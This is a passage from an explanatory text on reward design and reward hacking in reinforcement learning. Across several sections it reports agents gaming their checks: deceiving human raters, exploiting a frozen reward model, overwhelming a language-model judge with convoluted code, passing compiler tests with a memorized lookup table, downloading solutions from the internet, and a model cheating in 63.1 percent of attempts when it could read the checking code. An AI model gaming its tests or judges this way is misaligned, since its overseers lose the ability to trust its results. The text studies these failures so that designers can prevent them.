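This is better than the −200 for the safe line whenever p is below about 9 percent. A designer who accepts only a 1 percent risk has to set the total for a wreck at −2,180. But with that penalty, a boat that wrecks in more than about 5 percent of its attempts gets a better total by staying at the start. A beginner will almost certainly wreck more often than that. The designer could begin training at −400 and lower the total as the boat improves, as Knox and colleagues suggest for cars.

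If the boat rarely finishes at first, the designer can add a shaping reward based on changes in a potential, which depends on the boat's position along the course. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends keeps the ranking of policies the same.

Designers need to test the success check separately. Suppose the course is a circuit with one line for start and finish, and the game records a finish whenever the boat crosses that line going forwards. A boat could back over the line, drive forwards again and finish on step 6 with a return of −6. Requiring the boat to pass checkpoints in order would prevent this, unless there is a shortcut between two of them.

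Other problems could remain. The reward leaves out the other boats, so the agent loses no reward by ramming them unless it wrecks itself. A bug in the simulator might throw a boat forwards after a collision, which the table wouldn't show. The designer would have to train an agent, watch it race, and compare its training times with its results on new courses and against new opponents.

### Learning the reward from people

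Some tasks are easier to judge than to describe. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the better one. A network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted those choices. If two clips score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

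If the reward model gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73 percent. The agent trained on these scores, and people compared new clips as the agent improved. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

#### The claw that seemed to hold an object

The same method produced the simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera. People approved of clips in which the claw seemed to be holding an object, so the reward model learned to score them highly. OpenAI fixed this by adding depth cues. A second camera might also have worked, and so might a separate check for contact between the claw and the object, which a simulator can detect directly.

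AI models now do some of this judging, and they can have the same trouble. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model scored clips of robots filmed from angles that hid what mattered. People noticed the problem when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered them again. But better angles can't show everything a judge needs to know. Two human raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation (0.78) but poorly for assistive robots (0.36). One assistive robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Video doesn't show force, so a judge needs that measurement as well.

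#### Exploited reward models in Atari

In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using reward models and kept the real game score as a separate measure. To test what happens when people stop giving feedback, they also froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the model's reward rose while the game score fell sharply. In Hero, the agent kept shooting at a spider and narrowly missing.

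The reward model had learned from clips that people had judged. The new agent found situations unlike those clips, in which the model's scores were wrong, and nobody was there to correct them. Continuing to collect judgements during training helps with this problem, but it wouldn't have helped with the claw, because the people themselves were fooled.

A similar exploit appeared in *Gaia2*, where a language model helped check an agent's actions. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to approve wrong actions. The gaming stopped after the researchers added a check on the style of the messages. Language-model judges can also be unreliable when nobody is trying to fool them. In Rajan's audit, a language model judged whether each new test would block a faulty fix. Of the cases where it judged that the test would block the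 fix, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and the model was wrong in 30 of those. Running the code is a better check than a language model's judgment when it can settle the question.

#### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, the 2017 paper with the robot that drives through lava, treats the reward a designer has written as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes only that this reward leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. For each possible true objective, the robot estimates how well following the written reward would have achieved it in those environments. The better the result, the more probability the robot gives that objective.

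In the lava example, the designer was thinking of an environment with grass, dirt and gold. Her reward would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmful, harmless or good, so the robot can't learn anything about lava from it. If the gold is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1, the robot scores 15 by taking 5 steps through lava and 11 by taking 9 steps around it.

| Route | Lava costs 10 | Lava makes no difference | Lava is worth 10 | Average |
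|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Around it | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises the average still drives through it. The paper therefore has the robot plan cautiously. If it chooses the route with the better worst case, it goes around the lava, because the worst case is 11 for going around and 5 for driving through. This caution also makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless or useful.

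The same reasoning could help the boat if its designer had written the reward for a course without a lagoon. On such a course, hitting targets and making progress go together, so the designer could want either. A cautious boat that met a lagoon would keep racing, because racing does reasonably well on both. But if the lagoon was there from the start, the reward already leads to bad behaviour in the environment it was written for, which violates the method's main assumption.

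Designers can now describe a task in words and have a language model write the reward. The description is also evidence about their intent, but it has gaps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods and developed two better ones. None of them consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the assistive and humanoid tasks. The paper notes that task descriptions usually say what to achieve but leave out much of how to do it, and it found that some were inaccurate. Asking the designer to rank a few episodes, as Muslimani and colleagues do, would provide evidence about what the description left out.

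Knox and colleagues object to all such methods because they see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective. In Atari, the researchers could compare the reward model with the game score, but driving has no equivalent score. Knox and colleagues suggest also applying the sanity checks to learned rewards. For example, a designer can calculate the reward a model gives a car that crashes halfway through a trip, even if nobody can read the rule inside the network.

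### Exploits that no reviewer would list

All of these checks mainly find loopholes that people can foresee. A reviewer who had heard of CoastRunners would ask whether a boat can collect the same target twice. But reviewers would be unlikely to ask whether a NetHack agent might eat a hallucinogenic mold and wait for a monster to look like the Oracle, or whether the circuit in the oscillator experiment might pick up radio waves from nearby computers. As Dharna and colleagues stress, such solutions surprise even the experts who build these systems.

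Even when designers foresee the general kind of exploit, they can miss the form it takes. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues used, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The designers expected an agent to try storing the right outputs for the test programs, so they also tested each compiler on copies with different variable names and spacing. One agent stored the outputs in a table whose keys ignored names and spacing. The table gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Changing the programs more thoroughly made the table fail on 98.6 percent of them, but only programs written fresh for each test would rule out the trick completely.

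Closing one loophole can also lead agents to use another. After the team removed the solutions from the saved history of some coding tasks, agents downloaded them from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because training runs had revealed many kinds of fault that reading the code had not.

Automated attackers can find loopholes that a person wouldn't think of, but they also miss some. After all of Zeng and colleagues' repairs, Claude Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 63.1 percent of attempts when it could read the checking code. A designer who has followed every step should therefore expect some loopholes to remain, and should limit the damage an agent can do when it finds one.
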